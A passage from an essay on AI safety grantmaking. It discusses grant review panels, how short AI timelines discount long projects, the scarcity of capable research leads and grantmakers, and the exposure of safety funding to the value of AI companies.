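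Manifund reports that the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. The panel can advise against a grant but can't veto it. A funder could also ask researchers to keep risky results private, though this would make the safety benefits harder to share.

### Too little time and too few people

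Slow research is worth less if powerful AI arrives soon. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that AI becomes so advanced that new safety research comes too late. A one-year project then has an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project has a 33 percent chance. The longer project would need to be about 2.4 times as valuable to justify the same grant. Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as one reason for ARIA's move towards cybersecurity, where results come faster.

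This weakens the case for copying the Hughes programme's long appointments, but it doesn't rule out ambitious theory. If Resolution is right that AI can do much of the work, a project that once took five years might take two.

Money may also be less scarce than people who can use it well. Coefficient Giving encourages some organisations to submit bigger plans, and its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start new organisations for critical problems "that no one owns". Grantmakers are scarce too. Manifund could find only three publicly named staff working on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, for an expected $250 million in grants.

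About 740 applications to the UK's Alignment Project were unsuccessful, which suggests that plenty of people want to do the research, but it is less clear how many of those applicants could have led a good project. Twenty independent bets need 20 capable leaders. If a funder recruits them from teams that test models, the dependable side becomes weaker even though its budget stays the same.

### Safety money that depends on AI companies

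Both sides of the research barbell may also lose their funding at once. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) links the next wave of safety funding to the same listings.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80 percent of their value within two years. A commenter reported Claude's estimate of a 10 percent chance, but thought it might be higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest individual donors to AI safety, are heavily exposed to AI financially. Funding a wider range of projects wouldn't help if all the donors lost money at the same time.

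Another comment suggests that this may not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled. That is partly right, but existing models would still need testing and monitoring after a crash. Funders could protect this work by setting aside several years of its budget in assets that don't depend on AI companies.
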